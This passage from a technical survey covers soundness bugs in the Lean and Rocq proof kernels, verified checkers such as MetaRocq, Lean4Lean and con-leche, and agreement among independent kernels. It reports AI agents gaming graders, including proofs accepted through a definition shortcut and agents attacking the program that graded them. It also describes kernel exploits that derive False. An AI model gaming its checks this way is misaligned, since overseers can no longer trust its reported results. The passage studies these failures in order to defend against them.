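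*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports a larger case that didn't involve any fault in Lean's software. In 2026, a group of AI agents worked on research problems, and Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. Agents can also attack graders outside mathematics. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes an incident in July in which agents attacked the program that graded them before attacking anything else.

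These examples show that systems find loopholes without anyone pointing them out, and that they use the easiest ones first. None of the examples involves a flaw in the kernel. A prover that can succeed with a loose definition or a lost warning doesn't need one. As developers close the easy routes, kernel flaws become relatively more attractive, but we can't tell from these cases how hard provers would then try to exploit them.

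### Directed bug hunts

In March 2026, Stérin asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of `False` in several checkers, with some hints from experts. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

Lean's official kernel may have been safer than the others. Rocq's kernel, for example, has a guard checker, modules and two fast evaluators, so it offers more places to look for bugs. But when Carneiro copied Lean's code for nested types into Lean4Lean, in or before 2024, that code already lacked the check whose absence made the Collatz proof possible. Opus 4.6 therefore missed at least one soundness bug, so its result for Lean reflects the limits of one model's search and does not establish whether the kernel was sound.

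The limit lasted about four months. On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for the bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Collatz proof followed within the week, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura's postmortem of 1 August lists six fixes from this search.

The hunt went on through August. De Moura published a second postmortem about it on the 24th, three days after the release of Lean 4.33.1. The release notes that Lean (2026) published for that version describe several faults that could make Lean accept false results:

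| Part of Lean at fault | Consequence | Independent kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier equality tests | Proof of `False` | nanoda rejects both known exploits |
| Test for whether something is a proposition | Proof of `False` | nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean4Lean probably lacks the bug |
| Reference counts in the runtime | Proof of `False` on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | nanoda unaffected |
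| Old versions of GMP, the arithmetic library | Wrong results in rare cases | Kernels that don't use GMP catch them |

Selsam reported the first of these using OpenAI's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it. OpenAI's models also generated an exploit for the faulty test for propositions. The developers had already repaired that test once, but they also had to repair an old copy of the code in the part of the kernel that handles inductive types. nanoda had caught everything on de Moura's list of 1 August, but three weeks later it accepted this false proof.

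The fault in the record of equality tests is the most interesting for the theory because it arose from the kernel's equality test not being transitive. To save time, the kernel grouped all terms it had found equal. Once it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it would also accept that a equals c, even though it would have rejected that equality before.

Each of those acceptances was correct under the written rules, in which equality is transitive, but the result of the equality test changed. A specially built declaration used the change to get a recursor whose type didn't match its computation rule, and `False` followed from the mismatch. So a kernel can be unsound even if its equality test never wrongly accepts two terms as equal, when another part of the kernel relies on the test giving the same result each time. The repair stores only the exact pairs that the kernel has compared.

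The developers also made the kernel type-check the recursors it generates, much as Adjedj had suggested in October 2024. A type-check alone would miss some mismatches, so the kernel now also tests that each computation rule gives a result of the expected type. The new check does not affect well-formed declarations.

The Lean Language Reference lists the equality fault again in its notes for Lean 4.34.0, released in September. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* counts three soundness issues in that release that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing by AI, so some of them are the August faults under a later version number. De Moura (2026) wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October AI agents had become "very effective at finding vulnerabilities" in Lean, including its kernel.

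These hunts are evidence that kernel flaws are not too few or too obscure for a search to find. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary training. A model asked to break a kernel has a different task from proving a theorem, and may also have the source code, hints and plenty of time. A prover in training typically gets a theorem, a length limit and a verdict. Its chance of finding the same flaw on any one attempt must be far lower, though it makes far more attempts.

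### False proofs that people put to use

People can also take a false proof that an AI system has produced and present it publicly. The prominent example is Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Paulson observes that language models had recently become quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures, so a refutation of Collatz wasn't obviously absurd. Trail of Bits did something similar with its "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, but disclosed the trick immediately.

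Cases like these show what gets past the checks people actually run. They are poor evidence of how the model behaved, because the same file could have come from a model asked to exploit the kernel or from one asked only to settle the conjecture. In Kumar's case, the little that is known suggests a deliberate stunt.

Rute wrote in December 2025 that amateur and AI-written proofs often didn't compile. He also warned of AI systems that exploit quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable, either through a true soundness bug or just by placing contradictory assumptions before the theorem. Someone who can't read Lean might publish such a proof without knowing it is false. Rute added that this had been "rare so far", but he was writing seven months before the Collatz proof.

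### Has a prover found a kernel flaw unasked?

None of these cases clearly shows a prover finding a kernel flaw without being asked to look for one. DeepSeek's model wasn't asked to cheat, but the fault it used was in the front end. The models in the bug hunts found real kernel flaws, but people had asked them to look for such flaws. The Collatz proof comes closest, and would count if the model found the exploit while genuinely trying to settle the conjecture.

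This is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for exploits. Companies don't usually publish the proofs that their models write during training, and an exploit that passes the checker produces no error message. Even published proofs get uneven scrutiny. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code, and Xena noted a month later that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

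The absence may also be partly real. Most of the known kernel exploits need a metaprogram that submits a strange declaration, which would stand out in a proof about prime numbers. A prover that had learned to prove `False` would also soon "solve" every problem it was given, including the canaries, and developers would probably notice a success rate of 100 percent. They would be much less likely to notice a model that used an exploit on one hard problem in a thousand.

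The argument is well supported for harnesses, where provers have repeatedly received credit for proofs that establish nothing. For kernels it is still a prediction, but a more believable one than it was in May 2025, because models have since shown that they can find kernel flaws when asked.

If a prover did find one, its developers might also struggle to decide whether it had cheated. They could reject a proof that used the bug in opaque values because it broke a plain rule about free variables. They would have no such rule for a proof that relied on unspecified behavior of nested inductive types. Unless somebody derived `False` from that behavior, or proved that nobody could, it would be unclear whether the prover had found a hole in the kernel or a legitimate proof using part of the theory that had not yet been described.

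## Machine-checked theories of Rocq and Lean

To decide whether such a proof is legitimate, somebody has to write down the missing rules and show that the checker follows them. Two projects are doing this in a form that a proof assistant can check. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, describes Rocq's theory in Rocq and includes a verified checker. Lean4Lean describes Lean's theory in Lean, but the version published in 2026 includes only part of the proof that its checker is correct.

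### From rules to a verified checker

The work starts with a syntax, in which every expression of the theory becomes a piece of data. Lean4Lean needs six kinds of expression. With the names simplified, they are:

```lean
inductive Term where
  | var   : Nat → Term
  | sort  : Level → Term
  | const : Name → List Level → Term
  | app   : Term → Term → Term
  | lam   : Term → Term → Term
  | pi    : Term → Term → Term
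```

Here `lam` builds a function and `pi` builds a dependent function type. In both, the first term is the type of the argument. Variables have no names and are numbered outwards from the nearest enclosing function. The proof of `p → q → p` that takes two proofs and returns the first is written `lam p (lam q (var 1))`, where `var 1` refers to the first proof and `var 0` would refer to the second.

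The typing relation is another inductive type, with one constructor for each rule. Its elements are derivations, trees that show rule by rule why a term has its type. If the definition omits a rule that previously existed only in a kernel's source code, anyone reading it can see that the rule is missing.

Next come theorems about the relation, for example that a term keeps its type when it computes. The last step is to connect the relation to the program by proving a statement of this form:

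```
check e = yes A   →   ⊢ e : A
```

If the checker reports that e has type A, then a derivation of that fact exists. This guarantee does not cover runs that return "no", end in an error, or never end.

Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner did all of this in 1997 for the Calculus of Constructions, an ancestor of Rocq's theory. According to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023), their verified proof assistant had a small interactive prompt, but its theory had no inductive types. Barras added them in his 1999 thesis, along with a hierarchy of universes, though apparently nobody formalized that part.

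### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Both projects study a system from inside that same system, which limits what they can prove. Löb's theorem, which MetaRocq formalizes in 6,000 lines, illustrates this limit. By this theorem, if a theory can reason about its own proofs in the usual way and proves "if P has a proof, then P", it also proves P.

Now let P be `False`. The statement "if `False` has a proof, then `False`" means that `False` has no proof, i.e. that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this statement also proves `False`, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

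One can still verify that a checker follows its rules, because this doesn't require the rules to be consistent. Gödel's theorem blocks a proof that the rules never lead to `False`, and therefore a proof of any theorem that implies this. One such theorem is normalization, which states that every computation ends and would rule out a proof of `False` in Rocq.

In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) aim to replace a "trusted code base" with a "trusted theory base". Users still have to trust that the theory's rules are safe, but no longer have to trust the thousands of lines of code that implement them.

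The verification is also somewhat circular, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs about Lean4Lean. If that kernel accepts a proof of `False`, it would also accept a bogus proof that Lean4Lean is correct. This matters little when a person is honestly trying to prove the theorem, because a real bug in Lean4Lean usually leaves a step they can't prove. It would matter more if an AI prover wrote the proof and was rewarded for each accepted step.

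### What MetaRocq has proved

MetaRocq grew out of a library that Gregory Malecha wrote in 2014 to represent Rocq terms as Rocq data. Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues (2025) report in *MetaRocq* that the project has about 250,000 lines, including 150,000 for theorems about the theory and 20,000 for the checker. To understand what the theorems mean, a reader has to study the definitions of typing, computation and cumulativity, which take only about 1,000 lines, compared with about 18,000 for Rocq's own kernel.

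In MetaRocq, two types are equal if both can compute to the same type, apart from differences that universe cumulativity allows. This definition does not depend on the types of the compared terms, so MetaRocq can define equality before typing.

The central theorem is confluence, which says that if computing a term in different orders gives different results, further computation can always bring them to a common term. In (1 + 1) + (2 + 2), for example, either inner sum can be computed first, and both orders can go on to reach 6. The proof uses a kind of step that performs any number of the available computations at once. For each term, one such step performs all of them. After a step that performs only some, one more step can reach the same term, so different orders of computation can always reach a common result.

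Rocq complicates the argument because a variable can have a definition, as in `let x := t in b`, and t may compute as well. MetaRocq therefore proves confluence for a term together with the definitions around it. Three further results follow:

1. Function types are injective. Suppose A → B equals A′ → B′, so that both compute to a common type. A function type can compute only inside its two parts, so the common type has the form A″ → B″. Both A and A′ compute to A″, which makes them equal, and the same goes for B and B′.
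2. Terms keep their types when they compute, a property called subject reduction. In `(fun x : A => e) a`, a derivation may give the function the type A′ → B′ and give a the type A′. Computing puts a where e expects an element of A. This is safe because A equals A′.
3. The equality test can trust a "no" about the parts of a type. The test computes two types until their outermost forms appear, and then compares the parts. If it finds that A and A′ differ, it can conclude that A → B and A′ → B′ differ too.

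*Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) presents a checker with a proof of soundness, meaning that everything it accepts is well typed. The 2024 paper also proves completeness, meaning that the checker accepts everything that is well typed. During this work, the team found that Coq's official checker was incomplete, which Coq 8.14 fixed.

The verified checker is a Rocq function, so running it efficiently requires translating it into OCaml. MetaRocq verifies much of that translation. Types and proofs have no effect on the result of a running program, so the translation removes them. Tabareau and colleagues give the example of a function that reverses a list whose type records its length. The function needs a cast from length n + (m + 1) to length (n + 1) + m, which the translation removes.

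A theorem guarantees that a program computing a natural number computes the same number after translation. Version 1.5 added an optional step that replaces types such as the natural numbers with faster built-in versions, but MetaRocq's *v1.5 9.1* marks this step as unverified.

### MetaRocq's assumptions and missing features

MetaRocq adds normalization as an axiom. The checker's proof uses the axiom only to show that the equality test terminates, but Rocq's consistency also follows from it easily.

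The second assumption concerns recursive functions. MetaRocq leaves the guard condition undefined. It assumes that some function returns yes or no for each recursive definition, and that renaming, substitution and computation preserve the result. The theorems hold for any guard checker with these properties. But if the guard checker accepted `boom`, the one-line proof of `False`, the normalization axiom would be false.

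A mistake in the guard condition, or in the rules for which inductive types to allow, could make the axiom false without making any of MetaRocq's proofs fail, because proof assistants don't check whether axioms are true. MetaRocq shows users exactly where they have to trust the theory, but it can't show that this trust is justified.

The verified checker leaves out modules, template polymorphism and eta. Carneiro notes that it can't yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks the last two. In September 2025, Tabareau and colleagues listed eta, definitional proof irrelevance and better induction principles for nested types as work in progress. They need those principles for MetaRocq itself, whose typing rules often use nested types to require that two lists match item by item.

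MetaRocq's verified checker is also a different program from the OCaml kernel that Rocq users run. *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker* (2025) notes that MetaRocq unfolds definitions by a fixed strategy, whereas the more advanced strategies in Rocq, Lean and Agda are undocumented and hard to reconstruct from the code. MetaRocq's theorems don't cover those strategies or Rocq's two fast evaluators.

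MetaRocq's developers differ somewhat in tone about how well specified Rocq is. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues call the theory behind it "very stable and reliable". Tabareau and colleagues describe the reference manual as semi-formal and partial, and add that nobody has worked out some combinations of features in detail, such as cumulative inductive types with local definitions among a type's parameters. Both descriptions can be right, since a theory can have a stable core while some combinations of its features remain poorly understood.

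MetaRocq is still updated for new versions of Rocq. Its package for Rocq 9.2, published on 16 June, contains the certified checker and proofs of confluence and subject reduction (Rocq, 2026). Rocq 9.2 itself came out in March with better support for nested types (Rocq, 2026). It can now generate the induction hypothesis for a list of subtrees if the user has registered a predicate for a property holding of every item in a list. Lean4Lean was developed in the opposite order from MetaRocq, with a full checker first and the theorems later.

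### Lean4Lean's checker and its relation

Lean4Lean can already check all of Mathlib. Carneiro timed it against Lean's official kernel, running both on a single thread:

| Library | Official kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own package | 37.0 s | 44.6 s | 1.21 |
| Batteries, an extended standard library | 32.5 s | 45.7 s | 1.40 |
| Mathlib together with both of these | 44.5 min | 58.8 min | 1.32 |

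He attributes most of the difference to Lean's compiler and how Lean represents data. Checking all of Mathlib takes an extra quarter of an hour, which makes it practical as a second check.

The theory behind the checker has a single relation with 13 rules. It covers both typing and equality:

```
Γ ⊢ a ≡ b : A
```

This means that a and b are equal elements of A, given the variables listed in Γ. "a has type A" is then short for `a ≡ a : A`. The rule for applying a function shows how one rule can do two jobs:

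```
Γ ⊢ f ≡ f' : (x : A) → B      Γ ⊢ a ≡ a' : A
--------------------------------------------
Γ ⊢ f a ≡ f' a' : B[a/x]
```

`B[a/x]` is B with a in place of x. Under the rule as written, equal functions give equal results on equal arguments. If f′ is f and a′ is a, the rule becomes the ordinary rule for the type of an application.

Carneiro's thesis had two relations defined in terms of each other. He conjectures that the new version is equivalent to the one in the thesis, and chose it partly because Lean has poor support for mutual inductive predicates.

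He has proved several basic theorems about the relation. Adding an unused variable to Γ never invalidates a derivation. Replacing a variable with a term of the right type preserves typing and equality, as does changing a variable's type to an equal one. If a term has type A, then A is a well-formed type.

The converse of the first theorem, called strengthening, remains a conjecture. It would mean that if two terms are equal in Γ and neither mentions a certain variable, they are still equal in Γ without that variable. This is not obvious, because the chain of equalities connecting the terms might pass through a term that does use the variable. In some type theories, a variable that stands for a proof of `False` makes all terms equal, including terms that never mention it. MetaRocq's developers found a bug in Rocq while working on strengthening.

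Inductive types enter the theory through a rule that lets a declaration add new equalities. The rule does not yet restrict which equalities a declaration can add. For now, each theorem includes its own conditions on them, so Carneiro could prove theorems about functions and universes before anyone had settled the rules for inductive types. Settling those rules will require a proof that the equalities they add meet these conditions.

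### How much of the checker Carneiro has verified

The checker's functions are mutually recursive, and Carneiro breaks the recursion at four of them: two that reduce a term, one that infers its type and one that tests equality. He has proved that each meets its specification. For example, if the equality test receives two well-typed terms and returns "yes", they are equal under the relation.

He hasn't finished the parts on inductive types, projections, or the function that adds declarations to the environment. The proofs so far cover a checker that examines terms in a fixed environment. The Collatz exploit worked by adding a nested inductive type to the environment, so it fell within two of the unfinished parts.

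The attempt had already exposed a bug before then. When the checker infers a function's type, the result may contain a term like `(fun x => c) a`, which the checker can simplify to `c` if `c` doesn't mention `x`. To justify this shortcut, Carneiro had to prove that the test for whether `c` mentions `x` was correct. The test reads a 20-bit field in the summary that Lean stores with every expression, and he couldn't prove that the field was always right. Working backwards from the failed proof led him to the overflow bug and its proof that universe 0 equals universe 1.

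Lean4Lean uses the same data structure for expressions as the official kernel, so the bug affected both. The shared structure helped in this case, but it also makes Lean4Lean less independent as a second check.

The fix still causes trouble for the verification. An overflow now crashes the program before it can give a wrong answer. But in Lean's logic, the field is still defined so that its value is always below 2²⁰, about a million, even for expressions whose correct value is larger. Carneiro currently assumes that the stored value is always correct. He calls this assumption unsound, although no running program can reach a counterexample.

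Because the assumption contradicts a provable fact, someone could use it to derive `False` and then vacuously prove every remaining theorem about the checker. Carneiro isn't doing that, but an AI prover asked to finish the verification might, so anyone assigning it that task would have to remove the assumption first.

### Typed and untyped equality

MetaRocq can compare terms without using their types, but Lean4Lean can't, because Lean treats any two proofs of a proposition as equal. Applying that rule requires knowing that the terms are proofs of the same proposition, so equality depends on typing. Typing also depends on equality, because a term of type A counts as a term of any type equal to A. Most of Lean4Lean's theoretical difficulties come from this circular dependence.

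MetaRocq's approach has trouble with eta. For functions, eta says that `fun x => f x` equals f. A well-known counterexample, which Carneiro and colleagues credit to Nederpelt, is this term:

```
fun x : A => (fun y : B => y) x
```

In `fun x : A => (fun y : B => y) x`, applying the inner function to `x` gives `fun x : A => x`, while using eta to remove the outer function gives `fun y : B => y`. If the term is well-typed, A equals B, so the two results agree. But a confluence proof that ignores types must also handle the ill-typed case, in which A and B are unrelated and the results do not reduce to a common term. Eta for pairs breaks confluence even without type labels. These problems help explain why MetaRocq still lacks eta, although Rocq's kernel has it.

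| | MetaRocq | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Does equality depend on typing? | No | Yes |
| Main route to injectivity | Confluence | None finished |
| Definitional proof irrelevance | In progress | One of the 13 rules |
| Eta for functions | In progress | One of the 13 rules |

The implementations of Rocq and Lean differ less than their theories. Lennon-Bertrand explains that both kernels mostly compare terms without tracking types. When a comparison fails, Lean infers the types and then tries proof irrelevance. Rocq tracks only which universe each term's type belongs to, which takes much less computation and is enough to recognise a proof of a strict proposition.

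### Unique typing

Unique typing is the property that any two types of the same Lean term are definitionally equal, as `LengthList Nat 2` and `LengthList Nat (1 + 1)` are. A proof about the kernel needs this property because the kernel drops type information. If the kernel finds that a equals b and that b equals c, Lean4Lean's relation lets us combine the two equalities only if they hold at the same type. If unique typing holds, their types are equal because both are types of b, so the kernel can validly combine the equalities without tracking their types.

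In his 2019 thesis, Carneiro proved unique typing together with the related statements that function types are injective, that equal universes have equal levels, and that no universe equals a function type. The obvious proof of injectivity would examine the last step of the derivation that A → B equals A′ → B′. That step may join two equalities through a middle term, which could be a complicated expression that only computes to a function type. Injectivity is stated only for pairs of function types, so it could not then be applied to either equality.

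Carneiro tried to avoid this problem by sorting derivations into numbered levels and proving the statements one level at a time. This failed because substitution can raise the level further than he expected. Substituting an argument for a function's variable x replaces the assumption about x's type with a derivation that the argument has that type. Substituting a derivation at level 3 into one at level 2 can therefore give a derivation at level 5, which the induction hasn't reached.

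All four statements are now conjectures, though Carneiro still believes them. The consistency argument still holds because a set-theoretic model can work even if some term has two unrelated types, and the thesis already contained a way to build the model without unique typing.

One possible repair is to write extra type information into every term, as Siles and Herbelin did for a broad family of simpler theories. Unique typing then becomes almost obvious. But the kernel's terms don't carry this information, so someone would have to prove that it can always be added consistently, and Carneiro regards that as the original problem in another form.

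The 2026 method of Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues, which doesn't need computations to end, looks more promising. They first tried it on a small theory with functions, eta and a type of all types. Nobody had previously shown even that terms in this theory keep their types during computation.

The new proof uses only ordinary induction on the natural numbers to show that function types are injective in a theory that is inconsistent by Girard's paradox. Injectivity therefore doesn't imply consistency, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proving injectivity for Lean inside Lean.

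Carneiro and colleagues have machine-checked versions in Agda, Lean and Rocq. The Lean version covers features including functions, pairs and natural numbers. The paper also covers definitional proof irrelevance, but their list of machine-checked features doesn't include it. They expect the method to extend to the full theories of Lean4Lean and MetaRocq, but as of July 2026 unique typing for Lean was still a conjecture.

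### Which theorems a checker needs

Proving everything about a type theory before verifying its checker could take decades, so it helps to know which theorems the verification needs. Lennon-Bertrand identified them for a smaller theory with functions, pairs, natural numbers, equality and one universe. The study adds about 10,000 lines to an existing Rocq formalization and verifies two equality tests. One uses types to guide the comparison, and the other ignores them, roughly as Rocq's and Lean's kernels do.

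| Goal | Theorems that are enough |
|---|---|
| Every "yes" is correct | Injectivity of type constructors |
| Every "no" is correct | Injectivity of type constructors and of terms |
| The test always answers | Injectivity of type constructors, and normalization |

Injectivity of terms means, for example, that if n + 1 equals m + 1, then n equals m. It also covers terms that are stuck on a variable. If f is a variable and `f a` equals `f b`, then a equals b. Proof irrelevance breaks injectivity for these stuck terms, because if `f a` and `f b` prove the same proposition, they are equal whatever a and b are. Lennon-Bertrand left such rules out of the theory, so the second row doesn't carry over to Lean.

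MetaRocq already derives injectivity of type constructors from confluence. In Lean4Lean, injectivity is the main theorem about functions and universes that remains unproved. Lennon-Bertrand advises such projects to treat the unproved theorems as a short list of assumptions and verify the program separately. The 2026 version of Lean4Lean takes much the same approach.

Proving only that the program's answers are correct is a weak guarantee, because a program that never returned an answer would satisfy it. Lennon-Bertrand therefore also proves that the program returns "yes" whenever the comparison rules it implements lead to "yes".

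Ignoring types can help an equality test finish. Suppose a variable x has a type A whose computation never ends. A test that ignores types immediately accepts that x equals x because both sides are the same variable, while a type-directed test first computes A and never finishes. The proof that the two tests accept the same equalities assumes normalization, meaning that every computation ends, so it doesn't apply to Lean.

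### What the two projects cover

In the following table, "missing" means that a project has no finished machine-checked account of a feature, even if its checker can handle the feature in practice.

| Feature | MetaRocq | Lean4Lean, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Universe levels | Covered, except template polymorphism | Covered; proof of a complete equality test for levels unfinished |
| Single and mutual inductive types | Covered | Missing; the checker handles them |
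| Nested inductive types | Partly covered: machine-checked translation to mutual types, recursors only on paper | Missing; the checker handles them |
| Termination of recursive functions | Assumed, as the guard condition | No guard needed; rules for recursors missing |
| Definitional proof irrelevance | Missing, in progress | Covered |
| Eta for functions | Missing, in progress | Covered |
| Eta for structures | Missing, in progress | Missing; Carneiro believes it is safe |
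| Primitive projections | Covered, without eta | Missing; the checker handles them |
| Modules | Missing | Lean's kernel has no functors |
| Injectivity of function types | Covered | Assumed, as a conjecture |
| End of every computation | Assumed, as normalization | False for Lean; the checker stops at a fixed limit |
| Consistency | Follows from the normalization assumption | Missing; Carneiro plans a proof that assumes large cardinals |

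## Verified kernels, independent checkers and smaller kernels

A specification gap does harm only if it leads a kernel to accept a false proof. A complete specification of Lean, with a proof that the kernel follows it, would prevent that, but the work was taking years while AI systems kept finding bugs. In the second half of 2026, Lean's developers therefore shipped a kernel with a consistency proof, made it easier to run several kernels on the same proof, and began to simplify the logic that every kernel must implement.

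### A kernel with a consistency proof

The new kernel, con-leche, has come with Lean since October 2026. De Moura describes it as the first kernel for Lean that is both written in Lean and proven consistent. Anthropic's models Claude Fable and Claude Opus wrote the program and the proof. Breitner supervised them closely for the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The theorem has this form:

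```
con-leche accepts E   →   E has a model in set theory
```

E is an environment, the kernel's store of accepted declarations. The model follows Carneiro's translation, so each constant in E stands for an element of the set that its type stands for. `False` stands for the empty set, so E can't contain a proof of `False`.

An environment grows one declaration at a time, and a model can be extended with each addition. Suppose an environment has a model and the checker accepts `Eq.refl 4` as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. That proof stands for an element of the set for 4 = 4, so the model can be extended to include it only if 2 + 2 = 4 stands for the same set. A consistency proof that builds a model this way must therefore show that whenever the checker treats two terms as equal, they stand for the same set.

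Proof irrelevance is easy to justify in this model, because all proofs of a true proposition are the same element. Letting proofs produce data is dangerous. Lean's checker let users extract a Boolean from a proof when it failed to recognise `Sort (imax 1 0)` as `Prop`. A model of such a checker would have to make true and false the same element, so nobody could complete a consistency proof for it.

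For universes, the consistency proof can rely on the fact that no set is an element of itself. In 2022, Carneiro used a lost successor to build a universe that contains itself. That universe therefore has no model, and a consistency proof for a checker with that mistake would fail at the comparison of levels.

Nested types need more work because Lean's kernel checks a private copy of a type such as `List Tree`, called `TreeList` here, and then replaces the copy with the original. The elements of the two types correspond one to one, and the recursor's computation rules can be proved to hold after the replacement. But the proof gives propositional equalities, whereas the kernel applies the rules as definitional equalities. Set theory has only one kind of equality, so the proved equations are enough to justify the kernel's rules there.

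Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he always thought people exaggerated their worries about the theory of nested types. The reduction to mutual types seemed plausible to him, and he expected any bugs to be in the "hairy bookkeeping" of the implementation. The July bug supports his view, since a missing check caused it. Still, he only found the reduction plausible, whereas a consistency proof provides an argument that a computer has checked.

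### From a verifying checker to a verified one

Breitner first tried something more modest. On 30 July, two days after the Collatz bug reached Lean's developers, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step of its work in a small built-in version of set theory. Writing `[e]` for the set that e stands for, the checker had to produce proofs of these facts as it went:

```
e reduces to e'     :   [e] = [e']
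e has type t        :   [e] ∈ [t]
```

For each proof such a checker accepts, users have to trust only the small set theory, but they get no guarantee about proofs it has not yet checked. Within a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib. Breitner then abandoned it as too slow, partly because of the bookkeeping and partly because sets keep less information than types.

The second difficulty shows up in the commonest step of all, applying a function to an argument:

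```
(fun x => b) a   →   b with a in place of x
```

The step is valid only if a is in the function's domain. Ordinary metatheory derives this from the typing of the whole expression, by examining which rules could have given it a type and perhaps using injectivity for function types. In the set-theoretic version, the checker may have established only that the expression's value belongs to some set, which doesn't show that a is in the domain. Breitner's checker had to infer the types again before taking the step, and he calls such extra work the "certification tax".

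Work on the abandoned checker produced a tool called lean-inductive-models, which Breitner announced on 17 August. It can use five basic types (equality, quotients, a type with one element, dependent pairs and the natural numbers) to construct any inductive type that Lean allows. It also produces ordinary Lean proofs of the computation, eta and projection rules. Someone who wants to model all of Lean's inductive types can therefore model the five and derive the rest. Breitner calls the abandoned checker a crucial step towards con-leche because of this tool.

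### Why consistency is easier to prove than agreement

Lean4Lean's verification relies on the written rules, so it needs a complete list of them, including the missing rules for inductive declarations. It also needs unique typing and a separate proof that the rules have a model.

A proof of con-leche's theorem can go directly from the program to sets. If the program takes a shortcut that no written rule describes, the proof only has to show that the two terms it treats as equal stand for the same set. An exact specification of nested types would have to fix the order of the motives in the recursor, or describe which orders it allows, while a consistency proof works with any order that has a model.

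This also applies to proofs that depend on unspecified behaviour. If an AI prover submits one and con-leche accepts it, the resulting environment has a model, so nobody can derive `False` from it by exploiting the gap in the specification, even though the gap remains.

The theorem does not guarantee, however, that con-leche accepts valid proofs. A program that rejected every file would also satisfy it. Only use can show that con-leche accepts enough valid proofs, and the results so far are good. According to de Moura, it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel. It is faster than the official kernel despite any overhead that certification still adds.

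### What users still have to trust

The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, the kind of assumption that Gödel's theorem makes unavoidable.

Users also depend on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. This is a real worry because Claude wrote the proof, and Lean's guidance treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. Breitner's supervision is one safeguard, and checking the same proof with different kernels is another. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares checkers, includes con-leche's Lean code, apparently with its proof, among the files that a correct checker should accept. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, accepts this code in 2.65 minutes.

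The theorem is about con-leche as a function in Lean's logic, but users run a compiled program. If the compiled code behaves differently from the logical definition, as in the string fault that Trail of Bits exploited, the theorem no longer applies to the program they run.

Breitner addressed this with a second kernel, con-ron. He used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation refines con-leche's algorithm. For acceptance, that means con-ron says yes only where the algorithm would. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean. The guarantee then passes along a chain:

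```
con-ron accepts E
  →  con-leche's algorithm accepts E
  →  E has a model in set theory
```

Rust has its own compiler and runtime, and con-ron doesn't use Lean's library for large numbers. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both would contain the same fault, so he recommends running the two kernels together. But they share an algorithm and a consistency theorem. If the definition of a model were too weak, or Lean had accepted a bad proof of the theorem, con-ron would offer no protection.

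De Moura expected Lean4Lean's verification to follow within a few months, and in December Breitner passed on rumours that AI had finished the theory, though nobody had published it. Verifying Lean4Lean would still be valuable alongside con-leche, because Lean4Lean follows the official kernel's code much more closely, so a proof about it would be better evidence about the kernel people use every day.

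### Agreement among checkers

Lean's older defence against kernel bugs is to have several people write kernels and run them all on the same exported proof. Slides from June 2026 (Lean, 2026) listed the official kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and Lean4Lean in Lean. According to the slides, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone". Carneiro conceded in the 2024 preprint that Lean is a poor language for a truly independent checker, but he chose it anyway because a kernel written in Lean can be verified in Lean.

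The Arena gives these programs a common set of tests. Breitner opened its first public discussion in January (*Lean Kernel Arena*, 2026). A participant asked about an error the site had found in nanoda, which accepted "theorems" whose statements weren't propositions. By December the Arena had 36 checkers.

The test suite has 97 files that a checker should reject and 150 that it should accept. Kiota correctly rejected 95 and accepted 147, and gave no verdict on the other five. One of those five was a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Kiota checked Mathlib in 36.8 minutes.

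Some of the bad files exploit the export format. An exported file lists each recursor with its computation rules and a flag for whether the recursor may compute without evaluating its proof. A checker that uses these entries without checking them will accept whatever an attacker writes there. Kiota recomputes the rules and the flag from the declaration, and rejects the tests in which the flag is incorrect.

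Another 30 tests have no required verdict, so checkers may give different answers without being wrong. Several appear to test known oddities of definitional equality. For recursion on accessibility proofs, kiota accepts that a equals b and that b equals c, but rejects that a equals c. It also accepts one term but rejects the term it reduces to.

### How much independence is worth

Some invented numbers show why agreement is attractive. Suppose that a randomly faulty proof has one chance in 1,000 of getting past any given kernel, and that the kernels fail independently. The chance that it gets past three of them is

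```
1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000  =  1 in 1,000,000,000
```

Now suppose that one in 20 of the faulty proofs that fool the first kernel exploits a flaw that all the kernels share. The chance of fooling every kernel is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 20,000. Adding a fourth kernel with the same flaw wouldn't lower that minimum.

The calculation changes again if an AI system searches for flaws. If the system needs 100 hours to find a usable flaw in one kernel, it needs about 300 hours to find separate flaws in three, because it can attack them one after another.

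| Kernels that must accept | Random fault, no shared flaws | Random fault, one in 20 shared | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 20,000 | 200 hours |
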